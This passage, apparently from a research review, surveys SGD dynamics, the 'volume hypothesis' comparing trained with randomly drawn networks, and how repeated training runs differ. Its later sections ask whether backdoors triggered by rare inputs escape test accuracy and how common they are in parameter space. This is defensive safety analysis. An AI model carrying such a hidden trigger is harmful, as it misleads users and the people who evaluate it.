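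The average factor is 1.05, so over 100 steps the average weight across many runs grows about 130-fold. But a typical run has 50 doublings and 50 tenfold reductions, which together multiply the weight by about $10^{-35}$. The mean logarithm of the factor gives the right answer:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 2 + \ln 0.1) \approx -0.805$$

A run finishes above its starting size only if it doubles in at least 77 of 100 steps, which happens in about three of every 100 million runs. Those few runs grow so large that they dominate the average.

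Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, prove the general rule. If an example's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, SGD converges to zero whenever

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln|1 - \eta h|\right] < 0$$

even if the average loss has a maximum there. In one simulation, they added a fourth-power term so that the average loss had two minima. Many runs started near one of the minima, but none converged to either. They also trained a network with one hidden unit 1,000 times at each of two learning rates. At 0.001, the runs reached the lowest loss. At 0.1, all of them ended at a saddle where both weights are zero and the network has learned nothing.

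Whether a weight can leave the region around zero depends on the step size. In the example with factors of 2 and 0.1, zero attracts SGD only at step sizes above $1/90$, or about 0.011, so in principle the weight can escape if the step size is lowered below that. But after 100 steps at a step size of 0.1, a typical weight would need about 58,000 steps at the best lower step size to regain its original size. After about 130 steps, the weight is too small to store as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to exactly zero, and it stays there at any step size.

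The 2022 paper acknowledges that these are toy cases. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the analysis to saddles where the noise vanishes. They point out that almost all networks start near such a saddle because their initial weights are small. In a test with two weights, the average loss had a sharp minimum, a flatter one and a saddle at zero. As they raised the learning rate, runs from either minimum jumped to the saddle. A theory based on the variance of the weights had predicted that runs from the sharp minimum would move to the flatter one.

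They found a similar boundary between learning and collapse in ResNet-18, a network of 11 million weights, when they randomly flipped some of the labels. With strong noise, accuracy was highest near that boundary. A small network trained with Adam also had a similar boundary.

### Barriers that bounded noise cannot cross

The formulas for crossing a barrier assume that the noise is occasionally as large as it needs to be. But minibatch noise is bounded when the data set is finite. If the slope somewhere on the way up exceeds the largest noise there, every batch pushes the network back down and it never crosses.

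*Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Shirokoff and Zaleski, 2024) describes regions that training cannot leave for the loss $F(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - x^2)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$ separated by a barrier. The two training examples have losses $F(x) + \lambda x$ and $F(x) - \lambda x$, so the noise either adds $\lambda$ to the slope or subtracts it. On the inner sides of the basins, the steepness is at most about 0.385. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, below that maximum, and the step size is small enough, a run that starts at 0.5 moves right and eventually enters the interval between about 0.88 and 1.09, which it never leaves.

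With $\lambda = 0.38$ and a step size of 0.33, SGD never crosses the barrier between the two basins. It has two stationary distributions, one in each basin, and the share of runs that end in each depends only on where they start and on their early steps. Replacing the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same variance makes the density at the top of the barrier about one 36,000th of the density at the minima, which wrongly implies that a long run would cross many times.

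In another of their landscapes, the middle basin is the deepest and flattest of three, but its walls are less steep than the inner walls of the outer basins. At intermediate noise levels, SGD can climb out of the middle basin but not back in, so even a run that starts at the global minimum eventually leaves it permanently.

Some proofs show that SGD has a single stationary distribution. *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* (2021) cites one that holds for any step size under certain stability conditions. The two-basin example must violate at least one condition of every such proof. A common condition is that a step from any starting point has some minimum chance of landing in each region that a fixed distribution covers. Plain SGD generally doesn't meet this condition, because one step can reach at most as many points as there are possible batches. Adding Gaussian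 noise to every step can make the condition hold.

Shirokoff and Zaleski's theorem covers only losses that are sums of functions of one weight each. The weights in a real network interact, so training may be able to go around a barrier.

### When the noise runs out

Noise can also be missing in most directions, or in all of them. At any point in parameter space, $N$ training examples produce noise in at most $N - 1$ directions, because the differences between each example's gradient and the average gradient add up to zero. For ResNet-18 and a data set of 50,000 images, that is less than half a percent of the 11 million directions. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights and see at most 146 million text sequences, so at any point more than 250 million directions have no noise.

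A run can still move outside those few directions, because they change as the weights change, as in the curved valley of the two-weight network. But the missing noise matters for proofs. In *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021), Wojtowytsch notes that the global convergence proofs he discusses assume noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that noise proportional to the curvature, unlike Langevin noise, does not move the weights along flat directions.

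An interpolating network may have no noise in any direction. Wojtowytsch proves this in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021). If losses cannot be negative, an example with zero loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. When every example has zero loss, no batch can move the weights. With squared error, a network can reach such a point exactly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is never zero at finite weights, so the movement slows without stopping.

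SGD cannot settle at some interpolating minima. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a theorem that extends the mean-logarithm test to typical interpolating minima. SGD stays near the minimum if the long-run average logarithm is negative and cannot stay there if it is positive. For example, if one weight has curvature 1 on half the examples and 25 on the other half, gradient descent on all the data settles at a step size of 0.1, because the average curvature, 13, is below the limit of 20. But each SGD step multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 0.9 or 1.5, so the average logarithm is positive and a typical run moves away. According to the survey, this setup greatly simplifies real training.

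### Weight decay, label noise and new data

Weight decay has opposite effects on different traps. At an exact fit, it still pulls on the weights, so the network moves to a point where the examples' gradients are no longer all zero and noise usually returns. But weight decay also favours symmetric settings, and *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) proves that a finite amount can turn them into local minima. In the two-weight network, a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|\theta|^2$ makes zero a local minimum once $\gamma$ exceeds 2, though a unit that contributes little needs a far smaller penalty.

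Fresh label noise, which changes some labels at random in each batch, prevents an exact fit and keeps the network moving. It also makes collapse more likely. For a single hidden unit whose activation has slope 1 at zero, Chen and colleagues show that zero attracts the weights if

$$\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2} > \frac{\left|\sum_i x_i y_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the strength of the label noise and the right-hand side measures how strongly the inputs predict the labels. With a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of strength 1, a unit that starts near zero tends to collapse if that signal is below 0.05.

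An unlimited stream of new data removes the limit of $N - 1$ noisy directions. It also rules out an exact fit if the right answer is partly random, as with the next word of a text. Symmetry traps remain because they hold for any example. In one test from the 2023 work on saddles, networks with 200 hidden units still collapsed when the signal was weak enough, even though every step used new inputs and noise.

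The ratio in the network with two hidden units stays fixed under all three changes because each still multiplies both sums by the same factor. Adding Gaussian noise to each weight would change the ratio, and so would using Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

### What this means for harmful regions

Some pixels in the handwritten digits are zero in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel has zero gradient on every example, so without weight decay SGD never changes it. If the weight starts at a value that would make the network dangerous when the pixel is nonzero, SGD cannot correct it, although changes in later layers may alter what the network does. SGD also cannot move the weight to such a value from a safe one. Weight decay would shrink the weight towards zero, while Langevin noise would eventually move it through both safe and dangerous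 values.

An exact fit has the same effect on the whole network. If a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient and its noise are both zero, so more steps on the same data will not change the network, even if it behaves dangerously on other inputs. New examples that expose the behaviour would produce a gradient again, but experiments would have to show whether training on them removes harmful behaviour in practice.

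Collapse onto an invariant set improved accuracy in the image networks and is not harmful in itself, but it can limit what later training can correct. If two units have become exactly identical, SGD cannot separate them with any new example, so it cannot make a correction that needs them to behave differently.

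## Trained networks compared with randomly drawn ones

To see how far training departs from sampling by volume, researchers can train many networks on a dataset, draw others at random until enough of them fit the same data, and compare the two groups. If training favours the kinds of low-loss network that fill the most parameter space, the groups should look alike. The results of these comparisons seem to conflict, partly because researchers have used the name "volume hypothesis" for different claims.

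### Versions of the volume hypothesis

The most demanding version of the claim is the Bayesian one, that training finds each function about as often as random drawing does once we discard the random networks that don't fit the data. If one function accounts for 70 percent of the parameter volume that fits the data, about 70 percent of training runs should end with it.

Under the basin version, a basin with twice the volume attracts about twice as many runs, but training may favour particular places within a basin. Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two low-loss regions is closer to this version, because the ratio of the regions' volumes outweighs the ratio of their densities.

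The generalization version, as stated in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), concerns networks whose weights are drawn from a fixed distribution. Among those that fit the training data, the networks that do well on new data fill much more volume than the ones that do badly. If so, a randomly drawn network that fits the training data should generalize well without gradient descent.

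Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose, for example, that three functions fit the training data. A and B are right on 95 percent of new inputs and C on 60 percent. A fills 70 percent of the fitting volume, B 20 percent and C 10 percent. If 20 percent of training runs end with A, 70 percent with B and 10 percent with C, trained and random networks have the same average accuracy, 91.5 percent. The generalization version looks right, but the Bayesian version is badly wrong. Suppose instead that A and C lie in one basin and B in another, and that 80 percent of runs enter the first basin and all of those end with A. The basin version then holds exactly, because the first basin fills 80 percent of the fitting volume, even though no run ends with C.

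Only the Bayesian version would let us infer the risk that training produces a harmful network directly from the share of the volume that such networks occupy. The generalization version could be true even if training found harmful networks a thousand times as often as random drawing does, as long as those networks were accurate on ordinary inputs.

### How often SGD finds each function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the Bayesian version on two-class problems. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs, so with 100 test inputs there are $2^{100}$ possible functions. They trained the same kind of network between 10,000 and a million times, each time from new random weights. In most experiments, they stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They counted how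 often training produced each function.

The other half of the comparison is the probability of the same function under random weights. For a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, this is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the volume of the function and $P(S)$ is the total volume of all the functions that fit.

Estimating this by drawing weights at random is infeasible for a training set of realistic size, because almost no draw fits the data. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of infinitely many tiny contributions. The outputs for any list of inputs therefore follow a joint normal distribution, whose covariances can be calculated from the architecture. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels then requires only algebra.

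For networks trained with squared error, they sampled outputs from the conditioned distribution, labelled each output by whether it was positive, and counted the resulting functions. For cross-entropy there is no exact formula, so they approximated $P(f)$ and $P(S)$ separately and took the ratio.

The probability that SGD found a function correlated closely with that function's probability under random weights. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. Under random weights, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities accounted for most of what SGD found. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a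 Bayesian optimiser". The choice of optimizer and batch size made smaller differences, and a change in learning rate could compensate for a change in batch size.

The Gaussian process is exact only at infinite width, so Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit. They cite evidence that the approximation works well for finite networks before training, but also a 2020 study in which Wenzel and colleagues sampled finite networks directly and found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian networks. The squared-error calculation also treats class labels as numbers to predict, so its posterior is not exactly the share of volume among all networks that classify the training set correctly.

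For rare regions, the number of runs matters more. A function that SGD finds once in a billion runs has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a million runs. The squared-error comparison covers only functions that both methods found. The cross-entropy comparison starts from the functions that SGD found, so it could reveal a function of tiny volume that turns up in one run in a thousand. But it cannot show whether SGD finds a function with a volume share of $10^{-12}$ once in $10^{12}$ runs or a thousand times as often. The close correlation is therefore evidence about the common outcomes of training.

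### Guess and Check

An older argument that volume matters was that the choice of optimizer seemed to make little difference. Huang and colleagues trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and two that use no gradients, and with every method the network generalized far better than a linear model.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested two alternatives to SGD. Guess and Check redraws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example, and Pattern Search adjusts the weights without calculating gradients. With small training sets, both methods gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that good generalization comes mainly from the shape of the loss landscape, and only secondarily from SGD's own biases.

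Guess and Check samples the fitting volume exactly, without a Gaussian approximation, but the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of labels. A random function matches $n$ yes-or-no labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so matching 16 labels takes about 65,000 draws on average, 32 takes about 4.3 billion, and 100 takes about $10^{30}$. Random networks produce some functions more often than others, so their figures differ somewhat, but the number of draws grows in a similar way.

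In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced its result to the initial weights. In one test, they used each method to find 2,000 small convolutional networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew every weight uniformly from between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8 percent. When they scaled the initial weights to the size of each layer, as is usual, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while Guess and Check hardly changed.

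Large initial weights hold SGD back because of the way the loss flattens out. Let $m$ be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the output for the other class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

which is about 0.27 for $m = 1$ and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for $m = 20$. With large weights, the outputs are large, so a network that has only just fitted the data already has almost no gradient. SGD then practically stops, with some training images still close to the boundary between the classes. Guess and Check is not affected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales both outputs equally and leaves the classification unchanged.

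Chiang and colleagues compared trained and random networks at equal loss, after dividing out the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein show that the result depends on what one divides by. When they divided by the size of each layer's weights, as Chiang and colleagues had, random networks at a given loss became more accurate as they got wider, but they became less accurate with width when the divisor was how steeply the output changes with the input.

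Peleg and Hein relied mainly on average test accuracy. Adding width improved the accuracy of networks trained with SGD but left that of Guess and Check networks about the same. The chance that a random network fits the data also stayed constant. Adding depth lowered accuracy for Guess and Check, and either lowered it or left it unchanged for SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

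The researchers also took networks that Guess and Check had found and trained them further with SGD. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet nearly all became more accurate on new images and ended up much like networks trained in the usual way. In these small tests, then, the networks that SGD finds occupy a minority of the parameter volume that fits the training data, which contradicts the Bayesian version. The basin version could still be true, because each random network may have been high on the side of a basin before SGD moved it to the bottom.

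The experiments always used two classes, with at most 32 training images of digits or 24 colour photographs. With so few examples, a network can fit the training data in many ways that misclassify other images.

### What theory predicts about width and depth

Alexander and colleagues replaced experiments with proofs by choosing a simpler problem, matrix factorization. The task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices,

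$$W = W_d\, W_{d-1} \cdots W_1$$

with an optional activation function between the factors. The number of factors $d$ is the depth, and the size $k$ of the inner matrices is the width. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns are enough to build it, so in principle one can recover it from fewer measurements than it has entries.

Guess and Check provably gets worse as the network gets wider. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of $W$ behave like independent normal random numbers. Suppose the matrix is 5 by 5, as in the experiments, and there are 15 measurements. The measurements fix 15 combinations of the 25 entries and leave ten independent combinations undetermined. Because the entries are independent, matching the measurements gives no information about those ten, so a randomly drawn network that fits the data predicts them no better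 than one that ignores the data. At finite width $k$, fitting the data can still give some advantage, but it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$ when the weights come from a normal distribution.

Gradient descent from small initial weights can solve the same problem. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for networks with two factors and no activation function, in which gradient descent comes close to the hidden matrix with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. Random draws can succeed far less often. If a reconstruction is good only when each of the ten unmeasured combinations falls in a range that holds a tenth of the random draws, then only one in $10^{10}$ of the very wide networks that fit the data is good, but nearly every run of gradient descent finds one.

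Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction much more than all the others. If each factor increased the ratio between the two strongest directions by 50%, the ratio would exceed 3,000 after 20 factors. A deep random product is therefore nearly rank one. If the hidden matrix also has rank one and the measurements are informative enough, a product that fits them is almost certainly close to the hidden matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure falls at least as fast as $1/d$.

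This second proof relies on the architecture matching the target, since the same preference for rank one would not help find a hidden matrix of higher rank. The first proof assumes an activation function that is symmetric about zero, which excludes ReLU. In experiments, however, the effects of width and depth also appeared with leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. The first proof also assumes a fixed tolerance for what counts as fitting the data, so a strict enough tolerance might still make Guess and Check work at any given width.

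Whether good networks are common among those that fit the training data depends on the architecture and the problem. In at least one setting, gradient descent has been shown to reach solutions that random drawing would almost never produce.

### Measuring volumes by simulation

Guess and Check cannot handle more than a few dozen examples, but physicists have methods for estimating the volume of states that random draws almost never hit. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to larger networks and more realistic tasks.

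They treat each weight as the position of an atom and the loss as the energy of the system. The entropy of a set of networks is then the logarithm of its volume in parameter space. To keep the total volume finite, they restrict every weight to between $-2/\sqrt{w}$ and $2/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the network's width. For each level of training loss, they estimate which test accuracy has the greatest volume and compare it with the average test accuracy of SGD at the same loss.

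Yang and colleagues tested a network of 362 weights on 250 images of digits. At a training loss of 0.04, the accuracy that took up the most volume in parameter space was about 76 percent, while SGD reached 68 percent. Typical networks also did better than SGD at predicting house prices and at classifying colour photographs, where the network had about 43,600 weights. When they retrained the last part of a language model for chemical formulas, typical networks matched SGD or did slightly better.

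A simpler simulation supported the result for digits. The weights moved under Langevin noise at a low temperature, and accuracy rose slowly towards 76 percent. Part of the increase came from the falling training loss. But accuracy still rose over time among steps with a loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the slow drift towards larger regions seems to have improved the network as well.

These results support the generalization version of the volume hypothesis and count against the Bayesian version. Typical networks generalized well, but SGD found less typical and less accurate ones. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes a similar effect in networks that fit the training data long before they learn the general rule. It compares optimization to cooling a liquid too quickly, because the network gets stuck in a state that generalizes badly.

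The advantage of typical networks shrank as networks got wider. In a task of predicting a number for each point on a plane, it had disappeared at a width of 1,000, or about a million weights. That comparison used Adam because SGD did much worse on the task.

### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tried to reconcile these results in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement, because Peleg and Hein had used very little. They tested this with networks in which every weight is either $-1$ or $1$. A network with $N$ such weights has $2^N$ possible settings, so the volume of a region is the number of settings in it.

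Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of settings that get $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples right. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it by a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. A walk that accepted every change would spend practically all its time among the most numerous networks, which fit almost nothing. The algorithm therefore accepts a move from $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$ with probability

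$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')}\right)$$

The walk always accepts a move to a rarer kind of network, but accepts a move to a kind a million times as common only once in a million attempts. If $g$ were known exactly, the walk would spend equal time on every combination of training and test accuracy.

Since $g$ is unknown, the algorithm builds it up as it goes:

1. Start with $g = 1$ for every combination, and a factor $f = e \approx 2.718$.
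2. After each step, multiply the value of $g$ for the current combination by $f$. This makes combinations that the walk visits often harder to return to.
3. Once the visits are roughly even, for example when the least visited combination has at least 80 percent of the average number, replace $f$ by $\sqrt{f}$ and start counting visits afresh.
4. Stop when $f$ is so close to 1 that further steps barely change $g$.

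The final values give the relative number of networks of each kind. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the walks occasionally exchanged networks. They considered only networks with at most five training errors. Each step required testing a network on the full training set and 10,000 test images. Runs with 300 or 600 training examples took between 274 and 645 hours.

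The comparison covers three architectures: a base model with 75,958 weights, a slightly deeper one, and one about twice as wide. The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example, followed by the average accuracy of networks trained with minibatches, both in percent.

| Images and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
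| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

Every gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base model on digits, the gap fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. With 600 examples, the wider model still had a gap of 10.2 points on digits and 11.7 on clothing. In three of the six rows, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples, though by less than the variation between training runs.

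The gap narrows partly because two accuracies that both approach 100 percent must get closer together. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks on all the data at once, without minibatches. In that experiment, the advantage of training grew with the number of examples when measured by the ratio of errors. A typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the base model with 30 examples and about 2.2 times as many with 600, when the base model got 88.5 percent of new digits right.

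The comparison also shows that training doesn't need minibatch noise to find these better networks. In 16 of the 18 combinations of data, model and training-set size, training on all the data at once gave a higher average accuracy than training with minibatches. Both methods used Adam's step rule, so the result may not apply to plain SGD.

### Why more data should help random networks

Pakman and colleagues also review an argument from earlier work on Guess and Check that explains why typical random networks improve with more data. In a simple form, it starts from a function that gives the wrong answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Such a function fits $n$ randomly chosen examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Let $p$ be the volume of the correct function. After $n$ examples, the volume of the fitting networks with an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$, relative to the volume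 of the correct function, is on average at most

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p}$$

If $p = 10^{-20}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this ratio drops below 1 after about 440 examples and is about 0.004 after 490. A simple correct function fills a relatively large volume, so a few hundred examples can be enough for random drawing to find a good network. For a complicated function with a volume of $10^{-20{,}000}$, the same formula gives about 440,000 examples.

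The amount of data does not explain the whole disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that typical networks beat SGD by 8 points with 250 images of digits, while Pakman and colleagues found that trained networks beat typical ones by 11.7 points with 300. Yang and colleagues' network had about 1.4 weights per image, and Pakman and colleagues' had about 250. Typical networks also beat SGD on Yang and colleagues' first spiral task, which had only 40 training points.

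The size of the network relative to the data may therefore also matter. That would fit the theorem about width and Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage shrinks in wider networks. But the two studies also differ in the kind of weights, the measure of volume and the training method. Pakman and colleagues also found that wider random networks were usually slightly more accurate than the base model.

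### Rare among the networks that fit

When training reliably outperforms the typical random solution, it reaches a region that is rare even among networks that fit the same data. Pakman and colleagues write that, with little data, SGD "consistently reaches atypical regions of parameter space". This is a stronger result than the finding that trained networks have tiny local volumes, because few random networks fit the data, so any network that does is rare in parameter space as a whole. Here trained networks are compared only with others that fit the data, and they are still unusual.

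Stochastic training does not find good networks through a long random search. In the test with 16 digits, Peleg and Hein trained each network for 480 steps (60 passes with two images per batch). Different random starts led to similarly good networks, whereas a search that depended on luck would have succeeded in only a few runs.

The gap in accuracy can shrink even as these networks become rarer, because their rarity also depends on how widely accuracy varies. Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of test accuracy among fitting networks narrowed with more data in every case. Suppose, for illustration, that this distribution is normal. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about one network in 30 million would be at least 27 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about one in 800 billion would be at least 7 points above it.

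The counts do not establish how rare the trained networks are at 30 examples. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes only within a band of ten percentage points of test accuracy around the most common value, and the trained base model lies 27 points above it.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, however, SGD ended among networks that were both less common and less accurate than typical ones at the same loss. So a region's share of the fitting volume does not show whether training will end there, even when the region's networks are less accurate.

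### What test accuracy leaves out

Mingard and colleagues compared individual functions, but the other studies describe a network's behaviour by a single number, its accuracy or loss on ordinary test data. A network could score very well and still behave dangerously on an input that is not in the test set. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 1 percent chance of containing it. Pakman and colleagues also grouped test accuracies into steps of ten images, so a fault on a single image would usually leave a network in the same group.

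The comparison by Mingard and colleagues has the same limitation, because it counts two networks as one function if they label every test input alike, even if only one has a backdoor. The probabilities for SGD and random drawing could therefore match exactly while the share of networks with backdoors differed greatly between the two methods.

More data does not solve this, because data that makes typical random networks accurate can leave the volume of networks with rare faults almost unchanged. In the formula above, 490 examples almost eliminate networks that are wrong on a tenth of inputs, but they reduce the volume of networks that are wrong on one input in a million by only about 0.05 percent. Even a million examples leave about 37 percent of that volume.

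Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in how they respond to later training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic to the same test accuracy. Some came from sampling high-volume regions, and others from training with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both groups had memorized new, noisy data, the high-volume networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task and the AdamW networks about 75 percent.

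The small size of the networks is another limit. A classifier of digits or clothing has no hidden aims and cannot deceive anyone, so measuring its volumes cannot show how common such behaviour is among large language models. Small networks can have backdoors, though, and the Wang–Landau algorithm can be used with quantities other than test accuracy. Although none of these studies tried it, one could replace $Q$ with the number of trigger inputs on which a network gives a chosen wrong answer, count the networks that fit the ordinary data at each value, and compare the result with the networks that training produces.

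## How far repeated runs of one recipe differ

A network that scores well on a test set may still have ended training in an unusual region of parameter space. The most direct way to find out how often this happens is to train many times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Since every run ends at different weights, researchers group the runs by behaviour and count the runs in each group. The counts estimate how often training ends in each group, not how long a single run spends there.

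### An outcome of one run in 133

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 small networks on lookup tables that map each three-bit string to another. The networks learned eight tables and the 64 ways of applying two tables in succession. For each combination, the researchers held back two of the eight inputs from training. A network would get these inputs right if it had learned to chain the tables rather than memorized the examples.

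On average, the networks got 19.6 percent of the held-back inputs right, but 0.75 percent of the networks, or about 375, got more than 90 percent right. The researchers also tested randomly drawn networks without training them, and none did better than chance. Gradient descent thus found a solution that random drawing did not, but only rarely. With a different recipe, which skipped the single tables and trained only on combinations, 5.55 percent of 7,000 networks passed 90 percent.

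Liška and colleagues then trained 1,000 more times from the initial weights of one of the best runs, and another 1,000 times from those of one of the worst. The two sets of results looked alike. Success depended on the random order of examples and weight updates. In this task, each starting point leads to the general solution only some of the time, so the successful runs do not correspond to a fixed set of starting points.

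### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the best-known study of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average.

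The researchers then used a diagnostic set designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. A model that does this would wrongly conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs and averaged 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

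D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. That data does not determine which of these networks a run produces, so the network's behavior on other kinds of data can depend on the seed.

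They contrast this with faults that come from the data and so tend to appear in every run. In one example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged to be cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink does help on such data, other runs would probably learn to rely on it too, so repeated runs can agree closely and still make the same mistakes.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 with 50 different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the distorted ones. The researchers also trained ten networks to detect eye disease, and these networks differed more from each other on photographs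 from a camera type absent from the training data.

Some of the variation between test scores comes from the test set itself. If two equally good networks make mistakes on different examples, one will score higher on a limited test set by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this effect from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. (Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task.) For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

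Random scatter of this kind could explain the small differences between the 50 image networks on ordinary images, but not their differences on photographs of objects in unusual settings.

Many comparisons of training methods have ignored the effect of the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

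### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so measuring how much pretraining varies requires repeating the pretraining. PolyPythias did this ten times at each of five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy on any of four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, 410 million weights, and had sudden spikes in training loss.

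This is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If outliers were equally likely at every size, two outliers would still be the same size about 18 percent of the time (9 in 49).

To see where the outliers went wrong, the researchers summarized the weights at each saved step with a few statistics and fitted a model that divides training into five stages. Ordinary runs passed through the stages in order, but the outliers fell back to earlier ones. Using stages fitted to three of the four smaller sizes, the researchers could also identify the two bad runs at the largest size. But the method could predict final performance reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

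Even ordinary runs often disagreed on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the final models scored about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on about 62 percent.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from five seeds at each model size, throughout training. They measured the differences with the KL divergence, which also defines the neighbourhood in local volume. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way, even though all were getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became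 more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The models differed more on rare words at the end of training than at initialization. Different runs can therefore predict well on average and still behave differently in situations that are rare in the data.

### Outcomes in two groups

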